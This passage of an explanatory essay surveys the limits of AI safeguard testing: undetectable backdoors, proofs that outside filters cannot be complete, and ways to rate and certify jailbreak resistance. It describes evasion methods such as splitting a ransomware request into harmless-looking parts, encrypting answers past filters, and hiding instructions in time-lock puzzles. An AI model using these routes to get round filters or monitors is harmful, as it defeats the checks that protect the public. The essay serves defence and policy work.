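This is consistent with randomized smoothing, which makes no assumption about the original classifier. Smoothing builds a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to the new one even if the original contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing as a defence, though it fails if the backdoor uses changes larger than the certified radius. They also propose verifying the training, including the source of the random numbers. A few more rounds of training by the buyer might not help, because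 the paper's backdoors built from digital signatures can survive them.

The threat is also narrower than the term "undetectable backdoors" suggests. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot give a backdoor this kind of protection. If training on the examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In his experiments on four language models, a simple secret trigger was easy to plant and to reconstruct, while a cryptographically hard one could be neither planted nor reconstructed. The defender must still obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

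### The limits of filtering

Developers who trust their model's training still rely on filters. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why no filter that judges meaning can be complete.

Glukhov and colleagues open with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can take the text of any program and always decide correctly whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. A filter that must recognise all malicious code faces this problem. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as they acknowledge. It mainly explains why virus scanners have never been perfect.

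If a user asks the model to encrypt its answer, the filter sees only the encrypted text. For any forbidden sentence and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. If no code can be ruled out, the filter has to block everything or allow everything. The proof assumes a model that can apply any code the user describes, which is realistic for one that can run programs. But to disguise a forbidden recipe as a specific remark about the weather, the user would usually have to know the recipe already. A user who doesn't know it needs a general cipher, whose output normally looks like gibberish. A filter can block gibberish, though this also blocks some harmless uses.

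The most practical argument concerns mosaic prompts, which split a harmful task across several requests. Someone who wants ransomware can ask for three ordinary functions in separate conversations: one that lists files, one that encrypts them and one that displays a message. The user must know how to combine them, so this helps experts more than beginners, although the model might also supply the plan.

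Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, controlling who has access to a model and monitoring how they use it. Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually, at least if they come from one account. A service that returned only pre-approved answers would block anything unexpected, but it would hardly be worth using.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a fast filter can protect a slower, more powerful model. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that would normally determine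 the wording of an innocent prompt. The result looks like any other innocent prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter does not.

The proof shows that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues designed it to solve hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They defend the exercise by citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed artificial. Extensions of the proof show that an attacker can also defeat slower filters if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key.

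This result covers only filters on prompts. If the model answers the hidden instruction in plain words, a filter on its output can still block the answer. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. All of these theorems concern filters that work from outside the model, so they don't rule out safeguards that use its internal activity, as Anthropic's more recent classifiers do.

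The three papers rule out only a general procedure that would certify any model by testing it from outside, which leaves room for certificates that cover attackers with limited resources. None of the papers shows that a particular commercial model is unsafe.

### Rating an attack by its difficulty

Security engineers have issued certificates of that kind for decades. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and give each workable attack points based on how much it demands of the attacker. The table uses the general scale in version 3.1 of the evaluation manual to rate two invented attacks on language models.

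| What the attack requires | Range of points | An expert breaks a model in six hours | A team breaks a better-guarded model in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded secrets) | 0 | 3 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 4 |
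| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 22 |

The easiest workable attack determines the result. It must score at least 10 points for a product to count as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential, 14 for "enhanced-basic", 20 for "moderate" and 25 for "high". The model in the last column therefore resists moderate attackers, while the other model does not reach even the lowest level. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would probably score about the same as the six-hour attack here, if AISI's testers relied only on public information.

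Publishing an attack can remove most of these points. If the team in the last column posted its jailbreak online, a layman could use it within a day, and only the 4 points for access might remain. The smart-card version of the scale handles this by scoring how hard an attack is to discover separately from how hard it is to use later, and a scale for language models needs to do the same.

The points also apply only to attacks the evaluators found or could foresee, so a score of 22 means they know of no easier attack. Their certificate is still more informative than "thousands of hours of testing", because buyers can compare the rating with the attackers they expect.

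### From testing effort to an estimate of risk

A difficulty rating does not show how much harm to expect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer hires people to try to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then uses the result in a model of how many would-be attackers would make that effort and how much the assistant would help them.

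A much simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to make a certain weapon, and one in 10,000 succeeds without AI, compared with one in 1,000 with the assistant's full help. Testers find that getting past the safeguards takes about 100 hours, and surveys suggest that only 5% of the 1,000 would persist that long.

| Situation | People who get full help | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
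|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards that take 100 hours to beat | 50 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| The same safeguards after someone finds a ten-hour method | 200 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The last row assumes that 20% would persist for ten hours. The new method quadruples the added risk even though the model has not changed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep estimating the effort after release, so that it can respond before the risk exceeds the level it has set.

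Most of these inputs are hard to know. Nobody has a reliable count of people who want to build biological weapons, and paid testers may be more skilled or less determined than those people. If the estimated number of attackers is off by a factor of ten, so is every figure in the table. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down its guesses, and critics can then substitute their own. It also shows which guesses matter. In this example, halving the share of people who would persist for 100 hours halves the added risk.

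### A minimum standard and a code of practice

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published alongside their test of four models, is less ambitious. It calls for developers to deploy safeguards good enough that no known or easily found version of the common jailbreaks from that test reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks.

Meeting the standard does not certify that a model is safe, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack, including those that adapt to the target. Failing it is much more informative, because a failure comes with a working jailbreak of a kind that developers of other models already have defences against. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures, including monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering its inputs and outputs separately, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead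 of one at a time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Both are sensible uses of a minimum standard. But a developer could pass by training a model on the listed techniques without making it much safer against others, so FAR.AI will have to keep changing the attacks, as it plans to.

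The European Union has made adversarial testing a legal duty for some developers. Its AI Act requires those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones, to conduct and document it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to several things that affect testing:

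- They evaluate their models with methods at least as good as the state of the art, which may include red teaming, and try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as realistic attackers would.
- They check whether safeguards hold up under pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning.
- They bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find any.
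- They report the results to the EU's AI Office, and update the report when something undermines its conclusions.

The Code sets no minimum number of testing hours and no maximum attack success rate. Each developer defines and must justify the level of risk it will accept. Two companies could therefore comply after very different amounts of testing, so a customer can learn little from a company's signature about how hard its model is to break.

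### A model certificate

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closer to specifying what a certificate should contain. GovAI asks developers to report safeguard strength separately for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Developers would also report results for each kind of biological risk, how often safeguards block harmless requests, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings appear. GovAI proposes combining such results into levels that indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand.

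A certificate along these lines, for an invented model, might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model A 3.2, released March 3, with classifier version 14, offered as a text chat service at default settings, without tools or file uploads |
| Claim | Resistance to universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, defined as one method that gets usable answers to at least 15 of 20 fixed questions |
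| Threat model | Up to three people who have broken similar models before, with public information, ordinary accounts and 40 hours |
| Effort | 60 teams working separately, 2,400 hours in total, all on this version, with a prize for every team that succeeded |
| Finds | No universal jailbreak. Four narrow ones, each answering one or two questions. Two remain unfixed |
| Check on the judge | The grader recognised all 50 successful answers planted among the results |
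| Harmless requests blocked | 0.8% of a sample of ordinary traffic, 11% of questions from working biologists |
| Residual bound | At 95% confidence, fewer than about 5% of similar teams would succeed in 40 hours |
| Not covered | Other subjects, longer campaigns, fine-tuning, stolen model weights, and attackers with better automated tools than the teams had |
| Expiry | September 3, or earlier if the model, classifier or settings change, or if anyone reports a universal jailbreak |

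The bound comes from the rule of three, with each team's whole campaign counted as one trial. It assumes that the teams resemble the attackers in the threat model and did not all start from the same ideas. The certificate includes the narrow jailbreaks because a reader may consider them serious even if the developer does not.

The expiry date is a judgement rather than a calculation. Six months is long enough for a customer to rely on the certificate and short enough that attackers' tools may not have changed greatly, although new tools could make it out of date sooner.

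If a sixty-first team broke the model the day after the developer issued this certificate, the certificate would expire, but its claim would not have been false, because at a success rate just under 5%, about three teams in every 60 would succeed.
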